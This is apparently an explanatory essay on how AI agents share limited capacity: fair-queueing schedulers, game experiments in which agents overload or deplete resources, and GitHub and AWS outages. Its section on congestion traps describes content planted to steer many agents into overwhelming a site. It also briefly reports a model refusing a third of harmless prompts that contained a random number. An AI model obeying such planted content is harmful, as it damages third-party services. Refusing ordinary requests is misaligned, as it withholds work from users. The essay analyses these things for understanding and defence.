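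Floyd and Allman (2008) presented *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* as a separate viewpoint rather than a rebuttal. They wrote that rough equality between flows had worked for twenty years with few demands on routers or on contracts between networks. It gave every user a reasonable chance of some bandwidth, and they knew of no reports of frequent congestion collapse or intolerable unfairness. They doubted that the internet community wanted people to get only what they paid for, and warned that wealthier users could starve poorer ones of bandwidth if nothing protected ordinary traffic. But they conceded that users could game the system and that nobody agreed on what should count as a flow.

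An earlier draft of Briscoe's paper drew other objections on a mailing list. Antonov (2007), in *why fair sharing?*, thought Briscoe had misunderstood the economics, since providers maximise profit and want to favour their most profitable customers. In the same thread, Wroclawski (2007) replied to Sergey Gorinsky, who had already pointed out that one application could pose as many flows. Gorinsky wanted to tie fairness to the people behind the traffic, but thought this "requires a very different network architecture".

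Floyd and Allman's empirical defence depended on most traffic coming from standard software that opened a modest number of connections. It is much less reassuring when an owner can choose how many agents to run. Briscoe's point about splitting applies to agents almost unchanged. His remedy is harder to apply to them, because it relies on every user having a paid contract with a provider, which services with free registration don't have.

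### Counting tokens

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) introduced the first well-known fair queueing system for language models, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*. They designed it to avoid the idle capacity that comes with fixed caps on requests. They couldn't apply the finish-time rule directly because the length of an answer, unlike the length of a packet at a gateway, isn't available until the model has finished writing it.

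VTC therefore updates each client's count while its requests run. When a request starts, the server multiplies the number of input tokens by a weight wᵢₙ and adds the result to the client's counter. It then adds a weight wₒᵤₜ for every output token. Output tokens usually have the higher weight, because the server can process input tokens in parallel but has to generate output one token at a time. When there is room for another request, the server picks one from the waiting client with the lowest counter. If a client returns after a quiet period and its counter is below those of all the clients already waiting, the server raises it to the lowest of theirs, so again no client can build up priority by staying idle.

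If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference between the weighted service they receive is at most 2U, where

U = max(wᵢₙ × L, wₒᵤₜ × M)

Here L is the longest permitted input and M is the most tokens that fit in the batch of requests the server is working on. If M is 10,000, an output token has a weight of 2, and the output term is larger, the service the two clients receive can differ by at most 40,000 weighted tokens, however long they have been waiting. Sheng and colleagues proved that no scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a gap smaller than half this limit.

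They also showed that a client with nothing waiting or running will have its next request started within 2(n − 1)U/a, where n is the number of clients and a is the server's lowest processing rate. This bound doesn't depend on how much the other clients send, but it grows with their number, so going from 10 clients to 100 makes it eleven times as long. An owner with 91 accounts can therefore take most of the capacity and lengthen the wait that everyone else may face.

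Giving clients equal token counts does little to protect response times, even when all the clients are honest. Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, ran one heavy client beside a well-behaved one. With their system, FairInference, the well-behaved client waited 3.2 seconds for the first token of an answer. It waited 28 times as long with VTC, or about a minute and a half, and 66 times as long with an ordinary server. These delays arise partly because a heavy client can push another client's cached results out of the server's memory. FairInference reserves some memory for each well-behaved client and sets a deadline for every token. It aims to produce each token at most a fixed delay later than the client would have received it with 1/N of the hardware to itself, where N is the number of clients. Extra identities raise N, so they still make this target slower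 for everybody.

### Four ways to measure use

Which agent is the heaviest user can depend on whether use is measured in requests, tokens, memory or elapsed time. A request takes up more of the model server's cache with every token the model reads or writes. *Competitive Non-Clairvoyant KV-Cache Scheduling for LLM Inference* (2026) measures this use as a memory-time area, which is the memory a request holds, summed over the time it holds it. For a prompt of s tokens and an answer of o tokens, the area is roughly s × o + o²/2 token-steps. A prompt of 10,000 tokens with an answer of 1,000 uses about 10.5 million token-steps, while a prompt of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 10,000 uses about 60 million, even though the total number of tokens is the same.

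Unless the server deletes them, an agent's cached results also stay in memory during tool calls, as *TokenCake* (Bian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains. Consider three made-up agents on a server that writes 50 tokens a second for each of them, ignoring the time it takes to read prompts:

| Agent | Requests | Tokens processed | Memory held (million token-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 short questions, each with 500 tokens in and 100 out | 100 | 60,000 | 0.1 |
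| B: one long document, with 80,000 tokens in and 2,000 out | 1 | 82,000 | 3.2 |
| C: two steps of 500 output tokens on a 20,000-token history, with a five-minute tool call between them | 2 | 21,000 | 6.6 |

A makes the most requests, B uses the most tokens and C uses the most memory. C also takes the longest, at 320 seconds, although the server spends only 20 of those seconds writing tokens for it.

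Designers have tried different ways to improve on counting tokens. *Equinox* (2025) points out that many short requests and a few long ones can add up to the same number of tokens and still be treated unfairly, so it keeps separate counters for the user's experience and for the resources used. *Justitia* (2025) measures each agent's use by the memory it holds over time. It then applies the finish-time rule to this measure instead of to bits, serving agents in the order in which they would finish under ideal sharing.

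None of these measures shows whether other agents were harmed. If the server has memory to spare, C's long pause doesn't harm them, just as Briscoe's scheme doesn't count traffic on an uncongested link against its sender.

### Duru and fairness between agents

Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, instead start from how much sharing a server slows each agent. They define an agent's slowdown as the time it spends waiting and running on the shared server, divided by the time the same work would take if the agent had the server to itself. Time spent on tools doesn't count. Because slowdown is a ratio, a task's length alone doesn't raise it.

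Slowdown also rises when the server is simply busy, so their system, called Duru, compares it with an equal division of the hardware. Suppose G workers (copies of the model, each on one or more GPUs) serve N tasks that have requests waiting or running. Each task is begun by one root agent, which may start sub-agents. If k of the task's agents are active, each is entitled to a fraction ρ of the speed it would have alone:

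ρ = min(1, G/(N × k))

The normalised slowdown U (unrelated to VTC's U) is the work an agent was entitled to divided by the work it completed. With four workers and eight tasks, an agent that works by itself is entitled to half speed. If it spends 60 seconds waiting and running, it should complete work that would take 30 seconds with no other tasks running. If it completes only 20 seconds' worth, its slowdown is 3 (60/20) and its U is 1.5 (30/20). A U above 1 means the agent has received less than its fair share, and a U below 1 means it has received more.

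Duru uses a table of timings, made in advance on an otherwise idle server, to estimate how fast an agent would have run alone. In tests on recorded agent sessions, the estimates were off by less than 2 percent on average and by 4.2 percent at worst. The method doesn't need to predict what an agent will do next.

#### Where the unfairness came from

Lee and colleagues traced unfairness to the hardware, the software that schedules each worker, and the router that assigns agents to workers.

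The hardware advances all requests in a batch together, so one with a long history slows the others. When half of the agents had prompts of 16,000 tokens and half had prompts of 176,000, the normalised slowdown of the short-prompt group was 19 to 24 percent higher, because the same delay is a larger proportion of a short job.

The scheduling software can keep a paused agent's results in memory, but this may block other agents. In one test with 100 recorded coding sessions, keeping the results in memory lowered the median normalised slowdown from 1.4 to 1.0 but raised the 99th percentile, the level exceeded by the worst-treated one percent, from 6.6 to 10.7. Continuum, which is built around this idea, reached up to 3.5 times the throughput of first-come-first-served scheduling, but its 99th-percentile slowdown rose from 3.5 to 25.5 on the same set of recordings as more agents ran at once.

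Limiting how many agents a router admits at once reduced interference on the GPUs, but the most delayed agents then spent most of their time waiting to be admitted. A router that used VTC's token counts rotated agents more evenly, but under heavy load this caused more recomputation, which slowed the agents already running.

#### The scheduler and its results

Duru orders waiting agents by U, highest first, at the router and on each worker. If the first agent doesn't fit in memory, the scheduler tries the next one so that capacity doesn't sit idle. That could leave a large agent waiting indefinitely, so once an agent's U reaches 1, the router admits it even if this exceeds the memory budget. The router then pauses agents that are busy with tools until memory use is back within the budget. If the slowdown of the most delayed one percent of agents passes 5, Duru adds a GPU, since reordering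 the queue can't make up for a lack of capacity.

Lee and colleagues tested Duru in 15 combinations of model, recorded workload and hardware, in which the agents needed 1.2 to 1.5 times the available cache memory. The baseline was ThunderAgent, a router that limits admissions, with first-come-first-served scheduling. Duru reduced the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown by an average of 44.4 percent, and its throughput was between 91.8 and 127.4 percent of the baseline. It improved fairness in 14 of the 15 combinations, by 13.8 to 79.5 percent.

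The exception was the Qwen model on Nvidia H100 GPUs with sessions from GitHub Copilot, where fairness got worse and throughput barely changed. Those sessions add a lot of new input for each token of output, and processing that input slows down generation for other agents on the same GPU. Duru can shorten the queue, but it can't remove this slowdown.

In a simulated replay of 48 hours of Copilot traffic, Duru finished 97.4 percent of tasks within five times the time they would have needed alone, compared with 93.4 percent for Nvidia's Dynamo router. Duru used 76 GPUs on average and Dynamo used 89. These are good results for fairness among agents that aren't trying to get around the scheduler, but the recordings contain no owners who changed their behaviour to exploit it. Since the same wait raises U more for a short job, an owner might gain priority by splitting one long task into many short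 ones.

### Principals first, then agents

Duru's formula already has two levels. It divides capacity among tasks, then divides each task's share among the agents working on it. A root agent that starts 90 sub-agents while nine other tasks are busy is therefore still entitled to a tenth of the capacity. But an owner can get a larger share by starting more root agents, because Duru counts each one as a separate task. With 91 root agents beside the same nine tasks, the owner is entitled to 91 hundredths.

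Hierarchical sharing divides capacity among principals first, then among each principal's agents, so a principal can't get a larger share by running more agents. With ten busy principals, each gets a tenth, and one principal's 91 agents get about 0.11 percent each. If some of those agents go idle, the others can use their share. Briscoe gives the example of a university that shares its connection equally among students, while its capacity relative to other universities depends on what it pays.

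To do this, a server needs information about which requests belong to the same task and which identities belong to the same principal. *SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), another scheduler for agents, takes hints about tasks from the software that runs the agents. Without hints, it tries to infer the task's structure from the sequence of requests. Honest clients benefit from providing hints, because a server that can identify their task can keep its results in memory. But an owner who would gain more by making one task look like many can leave the hints out.

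Principals are easier to identify inside a company, or when one bill covers all of a customer's keys. The weighted version of VTC could then correct the shares. If the operator knows that 91 accounts have one owner, it can give each a weight of 1/91. Together the accounts get a tenth of the service while they are all busy, but fixed weights would give the owner too little when some are idle. The operator of a service with free registration often doesn't know who owns an account, and the owner has an incentive not to disclose it.

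Even correct records wouldn't prevent all collusion. Two busy principals gain nothing by pooling their shares, since the total stays the same, but an idle principal can lend its identity to a busy one. If nine other principals are busy, the borrower's share of the capacity rises from one tenth to two elevenths. The server would have trouble detecting this, because the borrowed account belongs to someone else.

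## Experiments in which AI agents share a limited resource

Fair queueing needs an operator who can tell which agents belong to which principal. Without one, the agents would have to limit their own use or spread out. Researchers have tested whether agents do this, mostly in small games, and the agents have often done worse than if they had chosen at random.

### The El Farol problem

The economist W. Brian Arthur described the best-known game of this kind in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Every week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar. Those who go enjoy the evening if no more than 60 people come, and otherwise would rather have stayed at home. They know the attendance in past weeks but can't consult each other. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded, so a forecast that everyone shares turns out to be wrong.

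El Farol resembles a congestion game, which Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. Players choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, and what each player gets from a resource depends on how many others chose it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player gains by switching alone. But reaching it usually requires identical players to make different choices, and they have no rule for deciding who does what.

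### Three or four agents at the bar

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested language models in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each run, three or four agents shared a resource that could serve one or two of them per round. Each agent knew the capacity and the number of agents, saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds, and chose to go or stay away. An agent scored +1 for going when there was room or for staying away when the resource was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. The agents couldn't communicate. Most had a short personality description, such as cautious, contrarian or optimistic. In some runs, the software reversed 15 percent of their decisions at random.

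As a benchmark, Mori and Johnson used agents that request the resource with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests the resource half the time, and three or more request it at once, overloading it, in 31 percent of rounds. The smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8 percent of rounds, and the larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 percent.

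How often the agents overloaded the resource depended heavily on their personality. When three agents with the same personality shared a capacity of one, cautious agents caused an overload in 25 percent of rounds, about the same as the benchmark. Contrarians caused one in 70 percent of rounds, trend-followers in 81 percent and optimists in 89 percent.

Mori and Johnson then used a clustering algorithm to sort 154 agents into three types by behaviour. The labels are a little confusing, since the "Opportunistic" agents made the most requests.

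| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Rounds with a request during an overload | Longest wait for the resource (mean, in rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 |

None of the types resembled the benchmark, which had moderate demand and a regular supply. Mori and Johnson call the types tribes and suggest that similar reasoning led the agents to move together. Their figures are at least as strong evidence that the agents asked too often. With a capacity of two, an overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds imply an average of at least about 2.2 requests per round, which exceeds the capacity however the agents time their requests.

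The agents were also told to maximise their own scores, not to protect the resource. Under these payoffs, four independent agents reach a balance when each requests the resource about 65 percent of the time, because none can then gain by requesting more or less often. At that rate, they overload the resource in about 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models came close to this figure, so their result may reflect ordinary selfish play. The larger models did worse than would be expected from selfish play.

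It isn't clear that model size was the reason. Mori and Johnson caution that the runs also differed in personalities and in the method of adding randomness, and that the exact wording of the personalities may have produced the three types. They give no confidence intervals for the comparison. Some of their figures also seem to conflict. They class 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs with four agents as Aggressive. If those runs had overloads in 72.5 percent of rounds, their agents must have requested during an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds on average. But the average for all Aggressive agents is 20.6 percent, which is too low even if the other 23 never requested during an overload.

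A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used seven agents running very small models. When the capacity (C) was less than about half the number of agents (N), mixed populations that learned from experience caused more overloads than random choice at the rate C/N. When capacity was above about 60 percent of the number of agents, they caused almost none. Johnson also reports that some agents profited from scarcity, winning 84 percent of rounds while the system was overloaded in 91.5 percent. But the scoring rule also counts staying away from an overload as a win, so most of those wins gave the agents nothing they could use.

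### Fisheries and pastures

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested agents on resources that can run out for good, such as fish in a lake or grass on a pasture, whereas an overcrowded night at El Farol does no lasting damage. In the fishing version, five agents decide each month how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. The agents can therefore catch half the fish in a full lake every month without depleting it. Most models of the time emptied the lake, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did much better when they could talk to each other.

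*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) in much larger groups. Its motivating example is a rate-limited API shared by many users' assistants. Following instructions to be either selfish or collective, each model wrote strategies in plain language and then turned them into code. Because the code could play without further calls to the model, groups could have up to 256 members.

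In their shared-resource game, a restrained agent takes 1/(2n) of the stock each round and a greedy one takes 1/n, where n is the number of agents. If S is what remains and k is the maximum stock, the next round starts with

S + 2S(1 − S/k), up to a limit of k.

If all agents are restrained, half of a full stock remains and grows back completely, and if all are greedy, nothing remains. Under the formula, the stock shrinks towards zero unless more than two thirds of the agents are restrained.

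The formula also shows why larger groups have more trouble. One greedy agent among four leaves a full stock at 84 percent of its maximum in the next round, a drop everyone will notice. One among 64 leaves it at 99 percent, while still taking twice as much as its neighbours. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of peers with higher scores. In larger groups, the users ended up mostly selfish and poorly off. Because the selfish strategies came from instructions to be selfish, this result is evidence about users' incentives rather than the models' natural inclinations.

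### Why similarity is dangerous

Even agents that make few requests can overload a service if they all make them at the same time. Suppose 100 agents share a service that can handle 60 requests a minute, and each agent has a 50 percent chance of making a request in a given minute. If they choose independently, the service receives 50 requests a minute on average and is overloaded in only 1.8 percent of minutes. If they all make the same choice, the average is still 50, but the service receives either 100 requests or none and is overloaded half the time.

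Agents don't have to be identical for this to matter. Mori and Johnson give the variance of total demand when each of N agents makes a request with probability p and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The square root of this is the typical deviation from the average. In the example it grows quickly with ρ (the middle two chances are estimates that assume a bell curve):

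| Correlation ρ | Typical deviation from 50 requests | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 7 | about 7% |
| 0.1 | 17 | about 26% |
| 1 | 50 | 50% |

Throttling each agent offers no protection here, because no agent sends more than one request. The agents also do not need to collude or share an owner.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, found that recent models make very similar choices. Each agent had one job to finish before a deadline and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs a round and server B two. A had just recovered from a failure, but the delayed status report still listed it as down. In the main test, nine agents had one round left, and all saw the same record of a successful request at A. They could finish eight jobs if, for example,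 seven chose A and two chose B. If all nine chose A, they would finish six and leave B idle.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9. If each agent had chosen A at random 74 percent of the time, they would have finished 7.4 on average. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A could have guaranteed its success by choosing B. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

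The agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment couldn't see each other's choices, so they weren't copying one another. They responded in the same way to the same prompt. Evidence on whether agents copy others more than people do is mixed. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs and found that they generally followed the crowd far more than people had. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which agents trusted their own information in 61 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 51 percent for finance professionals. The behaviour that Ezaki and colleagues found could harm a service even if agents never copied each other.

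### Synchronisation and jitter

In 1993, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson studied this problem in much simpler machines, routers that send each other updates at regular intervals. Even routers that started at different times could become synchronized, because each restarted its timer only after sending its own update and processing any that had arrived in the meantime. When two routers' updates overlapped, both routers finished at about the same time, so they restarted their timers and sent their next updates together. Processing these took longer, which made it more likely that a third router would join them. Eventually the whole network could synchronize and lose traffic at regular intervals.

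Their remedy was to randomize the intervals, for example by having each router wait between half and one and a half times the usual interval. Engineers call this jitter. Very small random variations weren't enough to keep the routers from synchronizing.

Suppose something prompts all 100 agents in the example to make a request in the same minute. If each instead picks one of the next two minutes at random, the service gets an average of 50 requests per minute, and the chance that either minute is overloaded is about 3.5 percent. Jitter works here because the service can handle 120 requests in two minutes. It can't help if there are more requests than the service can handle while they are still useful. It is also hard to rely on when agents compete for something like concert tickets, because an owner gains by removing its agent's delay.

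Ezaki and colleagues tried a form of jitter across servers instead of across time. They added a random number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. This raised the number of finished jobs from 6.0 to 7.4 with Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. The numbers helped only when they differed between agents. In a further test with Sol, groups of nine agents finished 5.1 jobs when all nine had the same number and 7.3 when the numbers differed.

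The other models didn't benefit. Haiku and Luna still chose A almost every time, and Opus refused a third of the requests that included a number. Haiku did spread out when agents with numbers below 0.22 were instructed to choose B. Randomizing the choice in the software around the model seems more dependable than relying on the model to use the number.

### Congestion traps

If similar agents respond alike to the same message, whoever writes the message can partly control where they go. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports another experiment by the same team, in which 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. A road used by n of the 50 agents took 20 + 80n/50 minutes, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded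 the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes.

The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road. About 96 percent of the agents took the other road, often explaining that they expected everyone else to switch, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a single agent could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by changing roads, but the agents were still crowded onto the same road after 100 rounds. Groups of 20 people who received the same warning stayed close to an even split. Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20 agents, trips averaged 71 minutes when all received only the previous day's travel times, 65 when five received the warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did.

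*AI Agent Traps* (2026), by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described how an attacker might exploit such behaviour. It introduced the phrase "congestion trap" for publishing content designed to make many similar agents rush to the same limited resource. One of its examples is a valuable piece of information that so many scraping agents try to fetch at once that they knock out the site hosting it. The flood would come from other people's agents, whereas in an ordinary DDoS attack the attacker has to control the machines that send it. Each agent would have its own identity and a legitimate principal, and could stay within its rate limit.

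The attack appears to be a proposal so far, although, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap had documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper describes traps aimed at whole populations of agents as "more theoretical", and its discussion of congestion traps relies on game theory and on experiments with simpler learning agents. The closest demonstration it mentions involved human drivers, whom attackers could steer into a traffic jam by feeding false data to navigation apps. In the road experiment, one sentence made agents crowd together, but every agent in that simulation read the same message at the same time. An attacker on the open web would first have to get the content to enough agents at once.

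### From small games to real services

A group of three or four agents often overloads a resource even when its members choose at random, because the group is so small. In a large population, independent choices average out. If 10,000 agents each request a resource with probability one half and its capacity is 6,000, independent choices would practically never overload it. If the agents' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of overload is about 26 percent, the same as with 100 agents. Small games therefore exaggerate the risk of overload by chance and may understate how much similarity between agents matters on a large service.

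It is much less certain how similar real agents are. Agents working for different people have different tasks and histories, and start at different times. These differences might spread out their requests, as the random numbers did for Sol and Gemini, or have as little effect as the numbers had on Haiku. The way software presents information also matters. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports that GPT agents moving around a circle synchronized when they read numerical summaries of each other's positions but not when they read histograms. Claude agents largely did the opposite. A test of one model with one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other models or prompts.

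Most of these games also leave out queues and retries, which can make an overload either milder or much worse. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents in the server experiment a second round, crowding onto A did no harm because every agent eventually finished. On a real service, rejected agents may return while new ones are arriving. The games give good reason to expect agents to crowd together, but traffic records from real services, such as GitHub's under the load from coding agents in 2026, are better evidence of how much damage the crowding does.

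## GitHub under coding-agent traffic in 2026

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores the code of millions of software projects and runs tools for testing and releasing it. Coding agents use it much as human developers do, saving changes as commits and grouping the commits into pull requests, which are proposals to add the changes to a project. GitHub published monthly reports on its outages throughout 2026, and several describe overload that continued after its original cause had ended.

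### A load that doubled in four months

GitHub began work on a tenfold increase in capacity in October 2025. By February 2026 it had decided to design for thirty times its scale at that point, as GitHub (2026) explained in *An update on GitHub availability*. Vladimir Fedorov, the company's chief technology officer, wrote that the main reason was software development by agents, which had accelerated sharply since the second half of December. Fedorov gave newer figures in GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026):

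| Per month | April 2026 | August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 2.1 times |
| Merged pull requests | 90 million | about 130 million | 1.4 times |
| New repositories (projects) | 20 million | about 24 million | 1.2 times |

If commits kept growing at that pace, they would increase thirtyfold in about a year and a half. But commits are only a rough guide to load. A single pull request can involve a dozen systems, including code storage, permission checks, search, notifications and databases. It may also start automated tests on GitHub Actions, where completed runs rose roughly four- to eightfold between early 2026 and August.

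GitHub had also more than doubled its effective capacity in four months, according to its May 2026 report. By late summer the company had added more than 3 million processor cores and moved about 58 percent of its platform load to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, up from 12 percent in May.

The number of incidents fell from ten in April to five in August, even though commits doubled. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two in September, and eight in the next month's report. These counts are a poor measure of harm, since one incident in April lasted four minutes and another lasted more than 15 hours.

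### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes outages in which an overload sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended. These metastable failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages of a metastable failure. A system is stable while its load is low enough for it to recover from a temporary overload. At a higher load it still works normally, but it is vulnerable. A trigger, such as a burst of requests or the loss of some servers, then overloads it, and the overload creates extra work. If there is enough extra work, the system stays overloaded even after the trigger is gone.

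Operators run systems in the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90 percent of requests from memory, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, ten times its capacity. An empty cache refills only as the database answers requests, so the overload can also delay the cache's recovery.

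The researchers searched more than 600 public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, according to Huang's (2022) slides. They added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. Engineers' errors triggered about 45 percent and load spikes about 35 percent, and many cases had more than one trigger. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. Because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and many reports left out details, these figures don't measure how often such failures occur.

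Huang and colleagues argue that the root cause is the way normal optimizations interact, rather than one bug or broken machine. Brooker (2021) thought Bronson and colleagues had overstated how new their idea was, because engineers and researchers in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. The internet's collapse in 1986 had the same structure.

### How retries multiply

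Suppose an application calls a gateway, the gateway calls a service, and the service calls a database. Each caller makes up to three attempts before it reports a failure. If the database is down, the attempts multiply at each layer, so one user request becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts at the database. An agent that restarts the step after the final error, making up to three attempts in all, would raise this to 81.

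Retries add much less load when only some attempts fail. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, and the callers between them allow up to m attempts, the average number of attempts is

1 + p + p² + … + pᵐ⁻¹ = (1 − pᵐ)/(1 − p)

| Attempts that fail | Average attempts, one layer (m = 3) | Average attempts, three layers (m = 27) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
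| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

On a healthy service, three layers of retries add hardly more load than one, so engineers may not notice the danger until the database is failing.

Retries at even a single layer can keep an outage going after the original fault ends. Suppose a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second runs safely at 800, and its clients try each request up to three times. A brief fault slows the service, requests time out, and retries raise the load to 2,400 a second. When the fault ends, the service can again process 1,000 a second, and users still make only 800 new requests. But the queue is now so long that clients give up before the service reaches their requests. The service works at full speed on abandoned requests, so nearly every attempt still fails and retries keep the load at 2,400.

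The queue grows by 1,400 requests each second, so after a minute it holds 84,000. The service can recover only if the total load falls below 1,000 requests a second, which means fewer than 333 new requests a second if clients send each one three times. Before the fault, 800 new requests a second was safe, but now even 400 is too much. Charapko (2024) gives a similar example with a capacity of 1,000, a normal load of 750 and a recovery threshold of 500. Recovery can be slow even below the threshold. At 320 new requests a second, the service would have 40 requests a second to spare and need 35 minutes to clear the 84,000 queued requests. Engineers can speed this up by discarding the queue, often by restarting the servers.

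### Three outages in August

According to GitHub's August 2026 report, engineers deployed a routine update on August 6 to an internal service that turns events, such as new commits, into jobs for GitHub Actions. Installing the update meant replacing running copies of the service, which briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic moved to other sites that were already near their limits. At those sites, the sidecars (helper programs that handle the service's network traffic) slowed down or ran out of memory, and errors spread across several server clusters. The engineers confirmed that the update itself was sound by rolling it back.

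The engineers spent about two hours adding capacity and throttling incoming work, but the outage lasted nearly eleven hours. A large backlog remained, and an old bug assigned cancelled jobs to the machines that run Actions. The machines got stuck retrying those jobs instead of starting valid ones, which kept the backlog from clearing. To end the outage, the engineers had to stop the retries, drain the queues and raise internal rate limits that were slowing recovery.

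That service still ran entirely in GitHub's own data centres. In its July 2026 report, published after the outage, GitHub explained that it had not prioritised moving the service to Azure, partly because the service could queue work when something went wrong. Queues help with short interruptions, but this one also preserved the work that prolonged the outage.

On August 17, traffic reached a new peak and a sidecar hit its limit on simultaneous requests. GitHub's automatic scaling did not add capacity because it was monitoring the main service and not the sidecars. The overload spread to four load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, and then to the system that checks users' identities. At the worst point, about 20 percent of web and API requests failed, along with about half of some kinds of downloads. These figures come from GitHub's status page, as copied in *Incident with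 GitHub.com* (2026) by the monitoring company Pulsetic.

According to Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), retries made the outage worse in two places. GitHub's gateway retried failed requests and overloaded the internal load balancers. Separately, slow replies exposed a bug that made Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, repeat requests to the service that issues temporary access credentials for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. Traffic to that service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

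Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, about three hours after the outage began, but the token service took until 21:02. GitHub could not quickly change the editor on every user's computer, so its engineers reduced retries at the gateway, blocked token requests with status code 403 (Forbidden), and then gradually let the traffic back in. Scraping, the automated bulk copying of data, also slowed the recovery by adding load to the servers that handle code downloads.

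On August 26, a burst of events arrived at a busy time of day and saturated a database that GitHub Actions depended on. Switching to a backup copy helped only briefly. Engineers had to throttle the incoming work by hand because nothing did so automatically, and their first limits were slightly too high to protect the database. They then raised the limits gradually as it recovered. The outage lasted almost three hours.

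The August 6 and August 17 outages fit the metastable pattern well, because GitHub identified the work that kept each overload going. The August 26 outage is less clear. Retries or fallback requests may have prolonged it, but a peak larger than the database could handle might explain it just as well.

### AWS's recovery system in October 2025

This kind of failure can happen without coding agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that began late on October 19, 2025, when two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and emptied the record that directs traffic to DynamoDB, a widely used database service. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 the next morning, but EC2, which rents out virtual servers, still could not start new ones reliably.

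An internal EC2 system maintains a lease on each physical server and can place new customers only on servers with a current lease. The checks that renew the leases depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them across the whole fleet. There were so many leases to renew that attempts timed out before they finished, and the system then queued more. AWS called this "congestive collapse".

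Suppose, for example, that a system renews 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expires after five minutes. It can clear a queue of 5,000 in time. In a queue of 50,000, an attempt at the back would have to wait 50 minutes, so it expires and the server has to try again. If expired attempts still take up processing time, the system can stay busy while renewing very few leases.

AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting machines, which emptied their queues. The system had renewed all the leases by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

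The delay also created a backlog of network settings for new virtual servers, which another system took until 10:36 to clear. Meanwhile, automatic health checks tested new servers before their settings had arrived, so the checks alternated between failing and passing. This overloaded the checking system and led AWS's automation to take working load-balancing capacity out of service. Engineers disabled that automation at 9:36. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and AWS did not cite a surge in demand, from agents or anyone else, as its cause.

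### What agents contributed at GitHub

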